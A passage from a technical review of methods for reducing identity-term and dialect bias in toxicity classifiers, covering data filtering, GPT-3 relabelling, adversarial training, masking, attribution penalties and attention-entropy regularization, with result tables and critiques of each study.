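The other methods remove tweets without a list of suspect words, on the theory that the easiest examples lead a model to rely on shortcuts. AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on parts of the data and discards tweets that most of them label correctly. DataMaps tracks the probability RoBERTa assigns to each tweet's correct label during training. It then sorts the tweets into easy, hard and ambiguous groups, where the ambiguous tweets are those whose probability fluctuates. For each method, the researchers kept a third of the training set and compared the result with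 that of a random third.

The table shows accuracy on all test tweets and false positive rates on four kinds of tweet. The slur column includes reclaimed slurs and outdated terms for minorities.

| Training | Accuracy | Neutral identity terms | Slurs | Swear words | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 10.2% | 85.7% | 64.7% | 16.8% |
| Ensemble, swear words | 89.7% | 14.0% | 85.7% | 43.7% | – |
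| Ensemble, all listed words | 90.4% | 11.2% | 71.4% | 44.6% | – |
| Ensemble, dialect | – | – | – | – | 16.1% |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 83.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% |
| AFLite | 93.9% | 11.3% | 85.7% | 68.0% | 16.8% |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 94.3% | 7.4% | 85.7% | 64.4% | 16.0% |
| DataMaps, hard | 94.5% | 6.3% | 85.7% | 62.0% | 13.7% |
| DataMaps, easy | 94.0% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 60.3% | 19.5% |
| Corrected labels | – | – | – | – | 12.7% |

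No method was best in every column. The swear-word ensemble cut false flags on swearing by a third but increased them on neutral identity terms, perhaps because RoBERTa relied more on other words once swearing had less influence. The slur column is almost useless because its percentages are consistent with a test set of only 14 harmless tweets, where a single tweet would change the rate by 7 points.

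Training on the hard tweets was the best of the filtering methods overall. It cut false flags on neutral identity terms from 10.2% to 6.3% without reducing accuracy. Training on the easy tweets cut false flags slightly more, but the F1 score for tweets with identity terms fell from 89.8 to 86.8. With fewer false flags, the score can only have fallen because the classifier missed more toxic tweets. The easy tweets were also the third of the data in which identity terms correlated most strongly with toxicity, so weakening that correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee a less biased classifier.

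Zhou's group also tested the classifiers on 3,000 handwritten sentences whose toxic examples contain hardly any swear words, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell". Every classifier did poorly, though the ensembles did better than ordinary training and the filtering methods didn't.

To correct the labels, the researchers gave GPT-3 four sentences in African American English, each with a version in white-aligned English, and had it rewrite the training tweets in the same way. When annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier classified the rewritten version as harmless, the researchers changed the tweet's label to harmless. They relabelled 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in the dialect, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

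Training on the corrected labels gave the lowest false positive rate on the dialect, 12.7%, though training on the hard tweets came within a point of that. The advantage was clearer on tweets by people who had stated their race. The ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a gap of 5.4 points. Training on the corrected labels reduced the gap to 3.7 points, while training on the hard tweets reduced it only to 5.3.

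The same annotators labelled the training and test data, so errors in the test labels may hide some of the benefit of relabelling. But relabelling only changes toxic labels to harmless ones, so a classifier trained on the new labels will flag less of the dialect. Zhou's group doesn't report how much real abuse it then misses.

The rewriting also changed more than dialect. In one example, GPT-3 replaced a reclaimed slur with "guy", and in another it removed a swear word. The researchers warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English. They recommend recruiting annotators who speak the dialect.

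This study produced ToxDect-roberta, the model that later showed the largest bias between groups in Jin's experiment. Its download page, Hugging Face's *Toxic language detection*, describes it only as a RoBERTa-large model trained on tweets and doesn't identify the training method, so its result in Jin's experiment is not evidence against any particular row of the table.

### Hiding the group or dialect from the classifier

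*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses adversarial training to hide a tweet's dialect from the classifier. An encoder turns the tweet into a vector, which the classifier uses to predict toxicity. An adversary uses the same vector to predict whether the tweet is in African American English.

After ordinary training of the encoder and classifier, the researchers alternate between two steps. First they train the adversary to recognise the dialect while the encoder stays fixed. Then they fix the adversary and train the other two parts to minimise:

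α · L(toxicity prediction, true label) + (1 − α) · L(dialect prediction, 0.5)

L is the prediction error. The second term is smallest when the adversary predicts 50%, which means it can't tell the dialects apart. If this works completely, the vector contains no information about dialect for the classifier to use. Xia's group set α to 0.05, so most of the weight is on hiding the dialect.

The table shows how often the system wrongly labelled tweets in African American English as abusive or offensive. The Blodgett tweets are 20,000 unlabelled tweets that the researchers assumed were harmless.

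| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 tweets | 2018 tweets | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| 2018 tweets | Blodgett tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| 2017 tweets | 2017 tweets | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| 2017 tweets | Blodgett tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method helped on the 2018 tweets but not on the 2017 tweets. Xia and colleagues suggest that the 2017 test set was too small to show an improvement, because annotators labelled 97% of its tweets in African American English toxic, leaving 49 harmless ones. That may explain the third row but not the fourth, since the Blodgett set has thousands of tweets. The training data are a more likely cause. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports that 98% of the 2017 tweets in the dialect carry a toxic label, so a classifier has almost no harmless examples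 of it to learn from. Zhou's group had similar trouble with this dataset, where their word-list ensemble increased the rate of false flags on neutral identity terms from 25.0% to 28.6% and on swear words from 63.6% to 72.7%.

Even on the 2018 tweets, the encoder's output still contained some information about dialect. Across the two datasets, the adversary's accuracy fell by about 10 points at most, and longer training sharply reduced accuracy on toxicity. Xia's group reports false positive rates only for tweets in African American English, so the results don't show whether the gap with other tweets narrowed.

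Iftimie and Zinn tested how much the training set matters in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, written in 2020 and posted in 2025. They applied two adversarial methods to RoBERTa, including the one from Xia's group, and built two training sets from the 2018 tweets. Both sets had equal numbers of tweets in each dialect. In the first, tweets in African American English were more often labeled abusive, as in the original data. In the second, both dialects had the same mix of labels.

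With the first set, the methods barely changed the differences in false positives. With the second, a sum of three gaps between the dialects fell from 0.307 to 0.247 with one method and 0.258 with the other. But much of this drop came from the classifier making more mistakes on white-aligned tweets. The share of all tweets in each dialect that it wrongly labelled abusive or hateful changed as follows.

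| | Ordinary training | One method | The other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 12.2% | 13.0% | 12.0% |
| White-aligned English | 7.2% | 10.5% | 8.9% |

Changing the training data did almost nothing for speakers of African American English. Okpala's group likewise found almost no gain for some labels when they applied adversarial training to HateBERT. Some of the classification errors are only confusions between "abusive" and "hateful", but when Iftimie and Zinn merged the two labels, the sum of gaps hardly changed.

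For identity terms, hiding every mention of a group could remove information that the classifier needs, since hate speech is by definition aimed at a group. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, therefore separated three kinds of information: whether a comment mentions any group, what type of group it is (such as a religion), and which one. They fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments and updated the encoder's weights θ by:

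θ ← θ − η(∇J_toxicity − λ₁∇J_any − λ₂∇J_type − λ₃∇J_which)

Each J is the error on one task, ∇J is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. A positive λ makes the encoder worse at a task and a negative λ makes it better. The researchers could therefore train BERT to detect that a comment mentions some group while training it not to encode which one.

To see whether this helps with unfamiliar groups, they removed every comment about religion from the training data and tested the classifiers on those comments. They also compared the method with masking, which deletes the words most closely associated with each group. The table gives F1 scores for toxic comments.

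| | Trained and tested on all comments | Trained without religion, tested on religion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Masking | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hide which group | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Keep any mention, hide type and group | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Adversarial training preserved accuracy much better than masking, whose automatic word list also removed words such as "world" and "Europe". But Schäfer and colleagues trained each model only once, so gains of 0.01 or 0.02 on religion could be chance. On nine other datasets, the adversarial models did no better on average than ordinary BERT. Adversarial training also had little group information to hide, because a simple classifier could barely tell from ordinary BERT's vectors which group a comment mentioned (an F1 of 0.07). The classifier did slightly better, at 0.08, with the version that kept any mention. The study reports F1 scores instead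 of false positive rates, so it doesn't show whether fewer harmless comments about religion would be flagged.

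## Can a model be trained to rely less on listed identity terms?

Training can make a classifier rely less on listed identity terms, so that it wrongly flags fewer harmless texts containing them. This is a form of token-level debiasing, which reduces bias by changing how much single tokens affect the decision. The simplest method deletes the terms, but the classifier then misses hate that depends on who the post is about. In 2020, Kennedy and colleagues proposed keeping the terms and penalizing the classifier during training for relying on them. In their main experiment, a strong penalty cut false flags as much as deletion did, and the classifier caught more hate. A replication tried only a weak penalty on the same data and found a smaller benefit. It found no benefit on a second dataset.

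### Deleting or masking the terms

The sentence "Keep Muslims out of our schools" is hateful only because of the word "Muslims". Replacing that word with "phones" makes the sentence no longer hateful, and removing it leaves "Keep out of our schools", which could be an ordinary notice.

Kennedy's group deleted 25 terms, including "Muslim", "gay", "women" and "black", from the training and test posts. A fine-tuned BERT then judged 89.8% of harmless news texts correctly, up from 77.8%. But it caught only 60.1% of the 372 hateful test posts, down from 66.8%, so it missed about 25 more. The researchers also deleted random selections of the terms, from none to all 25, and trained a simple word-counting classifier each time. As false flags became rarer, detection of hate got worse.

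Masking, a milder version, replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the classifier can tell that a post mentions some group but not which one. Garg and colleagues masked 35 terms for a toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. The table shows the classifier's scores for five harmless sentences. "Christian" was not among the masked terms.

| Sentence | Ordinary classifier | With masking |
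|---|---|---|
| "Some people are gay" | 98% | 61% |
| "Some people are Muslim" | 46% | 61% |
| "Some people are Jewish" | 28% | 61% |
| "Some people are straight" | 2% | 61% |
| "Some people are Christian" | 4% | 16% |

The first four scores are equal because the classifier receives the same text each time. But the classifier now flags four harmless sentences instead of one at a threshold of 50%. The placeholder stands for many terms that often appear in toxic comments, and it scores 54% on its own.

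Masking worked better on real comments. It reduced false flags on identity terms, though the classifier also missed more toxic comments. The share of harmless comments judged correctly differed between two terms by an average of 3.9 percentage points, down from 8.4. For toxic comments, the difference rose from 8.2 to 11.4 points, so protection from abuse became less equal. Masking did almost nothing for terms outside the list, where swapping one term for another changed a harmless comment's score by 9.0 points on average, compared with 9.1 before.

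Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, found a similar trade-off on posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They ranked tokens by how strongly they predicted hate across all four sites. Two annotators then sorted the top 200, separating neutral identity terms from slurs and from unrelated words such as "people" and "country". On every platform, masking the identity terms gave lower false positive rates on posts containing such terms than the methods they compared it with. But when they tested classifiers on a different platform from the one used for training, suppressing the identity terms made the classifiers fairer but less accurate.

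### Measuring how much one word contributes

The alternative is to leave the terms in place and limit their influence, which requires a way to measure it. An attribution score estimates how much one token contributed to a prediction. The simplest way to calculate one is occlusion, which replaces the word with a blank and records how far the output moves:

φ(w, x) = s(x) − s(x with w blanked out)

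Here s(x) is the classifier's raw output for "hateful" minus its raw output for "not hateful", before softmax turns them into probabilities. A value of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of hate, and higher values mean hate is more likely. Suppose "Keep Muslims out of our schools" scores 2.5, and the score falls to −0.5 when "Muslims" is blanked out. Occlusion then attributes 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3.0 to "Muslims".

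That 3.0 depends on the rest of the sentence. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, give the example of a film review containing "not interesting". Blanking out "interesting" makes the review less negative, so occlusion counts "interesting" as a negative word. Similarly, part of the 3.0 comes from the combination of "Muslims" and "keep out", which is hateful.

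To separate a word's own effect from that of its neighbours, Jin, Wei and colleagues developed Sampling and Occlusion, or SOC. They first train a small language model on the classifier's training texts. For each word they want to measure, this model proposes replacements for the nearby words, while the word itself and the more distant ones stay the same. They then apply occlusion to each altered sentence and average the results:

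φ(w) = (1/K) Σₖ [s(xₖ) − s(xₖ with w blanked out)]

Here x₁ to x_K are the K altered sentences. The table works through three of them, with invented scores.

| Altered sentence | Score | Score with "Muslims" blanked out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Many Muslims work in our schools" | 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| "Young Muslims learn at our schools" | 0.1 | −1.1 | 1.2 |
| "Get Muslims out of our schools" | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 |
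| **Average** | | | **1.8** |

SOC attributes 1.8 to "Muslims" instead of 3.0, because the other 1.2 comes from how the word combines with its neighbours in the original sentence.

Jin, Wei and colleagues tested SOC and occlusion on film reviews by comparing each method's attribution scores for phrases, taken from a fine-tuned BERT, with people's ratings of how positive the phrases were. The correlation was 0.66 for SOC and 0.41 for occlusion. This is indirect evidence of how well each method explains the classifier, since a classifier may use a phrase in a way that people don't.

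### Adding the penalty to training

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises a classification loss L′, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Kennedy and colleagues add the squared attribution of every listed term in the text:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers the terms w that appear both in the text and on the list, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring the attributions penalises large ones disproportionately. It also penalises negative ones, which discourages the model from treating a listed term as evidence against hate as well as for it.

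Suppose the harmless sentence "Two Muslims live on our street" scores 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance of hate, and SOC attributes 1.8 to "Muslims". The correct label has a probability of 40%, so the classification loss is −ln(0.40) ≈ 0.91. The penalty is α × 1.8², or 3.24α. With α = 0.1, the total is 0.91 + 0.32 ≈ 1.24, calculated from unrounded values.

Suppose that further training lowers the attribution to 0.3 and the score by the same 1.5, to −1.1. The chance of hate falls to 25%, and both parts of the loss shrink, so this change would lower the loss even without the penalty. Training may still not produce it, because relying on "Muslims" helps the classifier with hateful posts. The right half of the table shows the same change for "Keep Muslims out of our schools", which is labelled hateful. Its classification loss is multiplied by ten because Kennedy's group gave the rare hateful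 posts ten times the weight when training on Gab.

| | Harmless, before | Harmless, after | Hateful, before | Hateful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of "Muslims" | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Score | 0.4 | −1.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Chance of hate | 60% | 25% | 92% | 73% |
| Classification loss | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 3.13 |
| Total loss, α = 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.30 | 1.11 | 3.14 |
| Total loss, α = 1.0 | 4.15 | 0.38 | 4.03 | 3.22 |

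For the hateful sentence, the classification loss rises if the classifier stops relying on "Muslims". The weak penalty is too small to offset that rise, so training on this sentence favors continued reliance on the word. With the strong penalty, no longer relying on it lowers the total loss.

The classifier can also keep the penalty low while still flagging the hateful sentence. SOC averages a word's effect across contexts, so it can be zero even if "Muslims" raises the score next to "keep out", provided the word lowers the score in friendlier contexts. Kennedy's group suggests this as a possible reason why the penalty did better than deleting identity terms, which prevents the classifier from using them in combination with their context.

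### The experiment on Gab and Stormfront

The main dataset was a random sample of posts from Gab, where hate speech is common. Of the 24,353 training posts, 2,027 were hateful. Kennedy's group trained a word-counting classifier on these posts and chose the 25 terms from the words it weighted most heavily. Some of the terms, such as "race", "religion" and "brown", don't name a group. The second dataset had 7,896 training sentences from Stormfront, of which 1,059 were hateful. The list for this dataset had only ten terms.

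To count false flags, the researchers collected 12,500 texts from the *New York Times* that contained the listed terms in equal proportions, and assumed that they contained no hate speech outside quotations. For Stormfront, they used 5,000 texts containing the ten terms. Since every text counts as harmless, the false positive rate is 100% minus the accuracy. The table gives averages over ten training runs on Gab, with standard deviations for the last two columns. F1 combines the first two columns.

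| | Flags that were correct | Hateful posts caught | F1 | Accuracy on news texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 69.9% | 66.8% | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8% ± 4.8 |
| Terms deleted | 67.6% | 60.1% | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8% ± 3.8 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 60.6% | 69.7% | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4% ± 4.3 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2% | 69.0% | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2% ± 5.0 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 64.3% | 69.4% | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1% ± 2.6 |

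The strong SOC penalty cut false flags on news texts from 22.2% to 9.9%, about as much as deletion did. The model trained with this penalty also caught 69.4% of the hateful posts, compared with 60.1% under deletion, a difference of about 35 posts. The weak penalty removed fewer false flags but gave the highest F1.

The standard deviations describe single runs, so the averages may really differ even where the ranges overlap. With ten runs each, the weak penalty's gain of 5.4 points on the news texts is about 2.5 times its standard error, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation. The strong penalty's gain of 12.3 points is about seven times its standard error, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The weak penalty's 1.6-point gain in F1 could easily be chance. A developer who trains only one classifier faces the full variation between runs. If results follow a normal distribution,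 a run with the weak penalty would do worse on the news texts than a run without it about one time in five.

The strong SOC penalty reduced false flags on news texts but seems to have increased them on Gab posts, the kind of text the classifier was trained to judge. The averages in the table imply that ordinary BERT wrongly flagged about 107 of the 1,214 harmless posts in the Gab test set, compared with about 109 with the weak penalty and 143 with the strong one.

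One possible reason is that the classifier replaced some of the identity terms with other unreliable clues. Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by their average SOC attribution before and after adding the penalty. Five of the listed terms were in the top 20 before, and none were afterwards. "Mosques", which was not on the list, also fell 260 places. The words that rose into the top 20 included "traitor", "poisoned" and "infection", which are plausible signs of dehumanising language, but also "alive", "ought" and "stayed".

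The gains on Stormfront were smaller, partly because there was less to improve. Ordinary BERT already classified 92.3% of the news texts correctly, and the strong SOC penalty raised this to 95.4%, while F1 barely changed. When Kennedy's group tested the Gab classifiers on Stormfront posts, the strong penalty lowered F1 from 42.8 to 39.2, almost the same as deletion (39.1). When the Stormfront classifiers were tested on Gab posts, F1 rose from 53.8 to 56.8, which is well within the variation between runs.

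The penalty makes training slower because the model has to process several altered sentences for each listed term. To limit the slowdown, the researchers used only five samples and a five-word window during training. One pass through the Gab data still took almost 20 minutes, compared with five for ordinary BERT and less than 13 for the occlusion penalty.

### A replication

In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated much of the experiment, starting from the original code. The table compares accuracy on the news texts. The SOC penalty was weak on Gab (α = 0.1) and strong on Stormfront (α = 1.0).

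| | Gab, original | Gab, replication | Stormfront, original | Stormfront, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 77.8% | 70.5% | 92.3% | 91.9% |
| Terms deleted | 89.8% | 84.4% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| Occlusion penalty | 89.4% | 90.2% | 95.4% | 92.6% |
| SOC penalty | 83.2% | 74.6% | 95.4% | 90.9% |

On Gab, the SOC penalty improved accuracy on the news texts by 4.1 points in the replication, compared with 5.4 in the original. On Stormfront, accuracy fell by a point in the replication but rose by 3.1 in the original. The replication's standard deviations for these four results were between 2.6 and 5.7 points, so neither of its changes is clearly different from zero. Without any debiasing, the two teams' results for ordinary BERT on Gab differed by 7.3 points, more than either team gained from the weak penalty.

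The replication is not a strong refutation, though. Purohit and colleagues didn't test the strong penalty on Gab, where the original study found its largest gain with SOC. They also write that they had no time to run SOC several times, so it is unclear what its standard deviations are based on. At least one figure must be wrong, because the F1 for the occlusion penalty on Gab, 56.5, is almost two points higher than the average precision and recall beside it allow.

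The occlusion penalty gave the most consistent result on Gab. It is simpler and faster than SOC, and it brought accuracy on the news texts to about 90% in both studies. But F1 fell by almost four points each time, so it had much the same drawback as deletion. The SOC penalty had the highest F1 on Gab in both studies.

Purohit and colleagues also tried the method on a new set of tweets, where the SOC penalty raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4 and the occlusion penalty raised it to 69.1. These gains are far larger than any on Gab or Stormfront, but they are only gains in accuracy. The researchers didn't report false flags on identity terms for the classifiers trained on tweets.

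### What the news texts can't measure

A classifier that never flagged anything would be 100% accurate on the news texts. Higher accuracy on them therefore doesn't show whether a classifier has learned to read identity terms in context or has become less sensitive to posts about the groups those terms name. On Stormfront, the occlusion penalty raised accuracy on the news texts by 3.1 points, but the share of hateful posts caught fell from 54.4% to 51.1%.

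Kennedy and colleagues judged each method by its F1 on hate speech as well as its accuracy on news. But the two scores come from different kinds of text. The Gab test set also includes posts that contain no listed term, so a classifier could miss more hate against Muslims, do better on other posts, and keep the same F1. A better test would use harmless and hateful posts about the same group, written in the same style, and report the false positive and false negative rates for each group.

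Newspaper prose is also an unusual sample of harmless text. It is professionally edited and contains few of the jokes, insults and personal remarks that surround identity terms on social media. Words like "white" and "race" probably bring in articles about the White House or an arms race, which mention no social group. The lower false positive rate shows that the penalty changed how the classifier treats these words, but it doesn't measure how much the penalty would reduce false flags on posts by Muslims or gay people.

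### Could the penalty hide the bias?

A penalty on attribution scores rewards the classifier for making a term look unimportant. That isn't necessarily the same as making it unimportant. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, used a similar penalty to conceal a model's reliance on a sensitive feature deliberately. Their models made predictions from tables of personal data, such as whether someone earned a high income, instead of from text. They took a trained model and continued training it with:

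L = L′ + (α/n) Σᵢ |∂L′/∂xᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of sensitive feature j, such as gender, for person i, and n is the number of people. The derivative measures how much a very small change in that value would change the loss.

After the extra training, six common explanation methods rated the sensitive feature as unimportant. In the income data, gender had been among the five most influential features for between 2,000 and 4,500 people, depending on the method. After the training, it was in the top five for fewer than 30, and the model's accuracy had fallen by less than three percentage points. But the models were more accurate than versions for which the researchers had held the sensitive feature constant, which suggests that they were still using it. Across ten combinations of dataset and feature, unfairness rose in some and fell in others, with no consistent pattern.

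A model can rely on gender even if the derivative of its output with respect to gender is close to zero for every person, because a derivative describes only how the output changes near a point. If the data code gender as 0 or 1, the output can be flat near both values but jump somewhere between them. Changing a person's gender would then change the prediction.

This trick wouldn't work in the same way against Kennedy's penalty, because occlusion compares the output with and without the word and so would register the jump. But SOC measures attribution only in contexts that resemble the training posts, so a term could still raise the score in a different kind of text. The average can also be zero while the individual differences are large, which is useful if the classifier is responding to hostile contexts but not if it is responding to something irrelevant. And the penalty compares each term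 with a blank instead of with terms for other groups. "Christian" is not among the 25 terms, so a classifier could treat "Muslim" exactly like a blank and still give posts about Christians lower scores.

The classifier can also identify the group from other words. A post about headscarves and Ramadan is recognisably about Muslims even if the word "Muslim" has no influence. In their review, *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) compare checking explanations for sensitive words to "fairness through unawareness", the much-criticised idea that a system is fair if it ignores the sensitive attribute. They also point out that explanations of single tokens help only with biases that people can recognise in single tokens. If a classifier wrongly flags posts in a dialect because of reclaimed slurs, and attribution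 scores highlight those slurs, someone who doesn't know how speakers use the words may think the flags are justified.

In the Gab experiment, the penalty changed the classifier's decisions about the news texts as well as its explanations. The word rankings are much weaker evidence because Kennedy's group calculated them with SOC, the same measure that training had pushed towards zero. The listed terms were therefore likely to fall in the rankings whether or not the bias had gone. Anyone who trains with such a penalty needs to check the result with error rates or with sentences that differ only in the group named, although Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that some attribution methods still reveal biased predictions after this kind of training.

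## Can token-level debiasing work without a list of terms?

Some token-level methods need no list, but there is little evidence that they reduce false flags. The best known is Entropy-based Attention Regularization (EAR), which trains a classifier to draw on the whole sentence when it interprets each word. EAR improved the ranking of English template sentences, but on one dataset the classifier then flagged nearly all the harmless ones. A later study found no fairness benefit from EAR. Other methods look for the problem words during training, or have the classifier judge whether each word is hateful in its context.

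### What a list leaves out

The 25-term list that Kennedy's group used shows how easily a list can miss terms. It includes "africans" but not "african", and "mexican" but not "mexicans". It has "woman" and "women" but not "girl" or "wife", and no word for immigrants, Christians or disabled people. To avoid such gaps, a developer would have to foresee every group that users might discuss and every form and spelling of its name, in every language on the platform.

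Even a well-chosen list covers only part of the data. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2022), in *Utilizing Subjectivity Level to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxic Comments Classification*, applied the same 25 terms to four datasets and found that between 4% and 21% of comments contained at least one of them.

### Attention entropy

EAR acts on self-attention, the mechanism by which BERT takes context into account. In each layer, BERT builds a new vector for every token by mixing in information from all the tokens in the text, including the token itself. To set the proportions, the network compares the token's "query" vector q with the "key" vectors K of all the tokens:

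attention weights = softmax(q·K / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The weights add up to 1, and each sets how much a token contributes to the mix. Each layer does this several times in parallel, and EAR averages the results.

Entropy measures how evenly token i spreads its attention, where aᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to token j:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

The table gives invented weights for two words in the same sentence, leaving out BERT's special markers.

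| | My | Muslim | neighbour | grows | tomatoes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Muslim", attending narrowly | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| "grows", attending widely | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The entropy for "Muslim" is −(0.80 ln 0.80 + 4 × 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.78. The entropy for "grows" is −5 × 0.20 ln 0.20 = 1.61, the highest possible value for five tokens.

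Giuseppe Attanasio and colleagues, who introduced EAR in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, argue that a classifier overreacts to words that attend narrowly, because it has learned to interpret them without their context. EAR therefore rewards wide attention during training:

L = L′ − α Σ Hˡ

L′ is the ordinary classification loss, Hˡ is the average entropy of all tokens in layer l, and the sum covers BERT's 12 layers. The reward applies to every token, so nobody has to specify which words are identity terms.

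The reward is very small, though. Before calculating the entropy, EAR passes the averaged weights through softmax a second time, which makes them more even. In the example, this raises the entropy of "Muslim" from 0.78 to 1.55, while "grows" stays at 1.61. Attanasio's group set α to 0.01, so changing every token in all 12 layers from the narrow pattern to the wide one would lower the loss by only about 0.007 (0.01 × 12 × 0.06). By comparison, the classification loss is 0.69 when the classifier gives the correct label a 50% probability. A small reward can still have an effect late in training, when the classification loss is close to zero.

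### What EAR achieved

Attanasio's group fine-tuned BERT on three datasets: 4,000 English tweets and 5,000 Italian tweets labelled for misogyny, and about 5,100 English tweets with many targets. They tested the classifiers on template sentences, half of them hateful. The English misogyny templates use 12 words for women, the Italian ones use 18, and the templates for the third dataset use 50 terms for many groups. The table compares EAR with the SOC penalty, which discourages a classifier from relying on listed terms. The scores are subgroup AUCs, out of 100, averaged over the terms and ten training runs.

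| | English misogyny | Italian misogyny | Many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 71.0 | 47.3 | 69.4 |
| SOC penalty, 25-term list | 78.1 | – | 56.2 |
| SOC penalty, without "woman" and "women" | 68.6 | – | – |
| SOC penalty, list translated into Italian | – | 45.5 | – |
| EAR | 80.1 | 48.6 | 74.3 |

The English misogyny results are the best evidence against lists. Removing two words from the SOC penalty's list eliminated its benefit, while EAR did slightly better than the penalty did with its full list. EAR also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 13%, compared with 37% for the penalty.

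All the Italian scores are below 50, so no classifier ranked the template sentences better than chance. The same classifiers had F1 scores above 80 on real Italian tweets, which suggests that the templates had little in common with what the classifiers had learned to recognise. EAR's gain of 1.3 points on these templates therefore only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that it adapts better to new languages.

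Weighted F1, which combines the scores for hateful and harmless sentences, sometimes fell when AUC rose. On the English misogyny templates, the SOC penalty raised the subgroup AUC but lowered weighted F1 from 58.2 to 51.9. On the templates for many targets, EAR raised the AUC by about five points but lowered weighted F1 from 50.2 to 40.1.

The second result is worse than it looks. Flagging every template sentence would give a weighted F1 of 33.3 and an F1 of 66.7 for the hateful sentences. EAR's scores were 40.1 and 67.5, which together imply that the classifier flagged about nine in ten harmless sentences. By the same rough calculation, ordinary BERT flagged about a quarter. Annotators had labelled 88% of the training tweets hateful, which may have made the classifier flag too much. A developer could raise the threshold to take advantage of EAR's better ranking, but at the default threshold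 it would flag far more harmless speech than ordinary BERT. On real tweets from the same dataset, EAR's weighted F1 was 83.1, barely above the 82.8 from flagging everything.

The study also reports BPSN and BNSP AUCs, which normally distinguish false positives from false negatives. Averaging them over all the terms removes that distinction. If every term appears in the same number of sentences, both averages are based on the same pairs, each with a harmless sentence containing one term and a hateful sentence containing another. The two averages are identical for every English or Italian misogyny classifier whose scores the study reports.

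Part of EAR's advantage may also come from longer training. Attanasio's group trained EAR for 20 passes through the data, but stopped ordinary BERT once its validation loss had not improved for five passes. Ten runs took 22 hours with EAR and 7 with ordinary BERT, although calculating the entropy adds little time. Training ordinary BERT for the same 20 passes would show how much of the gain comes from the reward for wide attention.

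Attention entropy can also help developers find words that a classifier may be relying on too heavily. The researchers ran an ordinary fine-tuned BERT on its own training posts and ranked words by their average entropy. In the English misogyny data, the ten words with the lowest entropy were mostly insults and sexual words, but also included "girls", "shut" and "trying". Some of these words are reasonable evidence of abuse, so a person still has to decide which ones are a problem.

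### Does attention show what drives a decision?

Researchers dispute EAR's assumption that a word's attention pattern reveals whether it has too much influence. In a 2019 paper summarised on UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace set out two conditions for treating attention as an explanation. Attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

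Three of EAR's four developers have questioned attention as an explanation. In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) found that attention gave inconsistent results and called its value for explaining hate speech detection questionable. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) is more positive. In tests on seven datasets, including hate speech, explanations based on attention could compete with leading methods and sometimes beat them. For each decision, that study chooses among the many ways to combine attention weights from different layers.

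BERT's design is another reason for caution, because each layer adds the attention output to a token's previous vector instead of replacing it. The vector for "Muslim" can therefore carry a strong signal of hate through the network even if the token's attention is spread widely across the sentence.

EAR could still work even if attention is a poor explanation of the classifier's predictions, as long as changing attention makes the classifier fairer. Wang and colleagues found that penalising attention to identity terms reduced several kinds of bias in BERT. But attention then became a much worse guide to which predictions were still biased, while occlusion remained reliable. Attention may therefore be useful for training a classifier but unsuitable for checking it for remaining bias.

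Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, tested whether wider attention really is fairer. They took classifiers that had finished training and multiplied the numbers inside the attention softmax by a factor β:

attention weights = softmax(β · q·K / √d)

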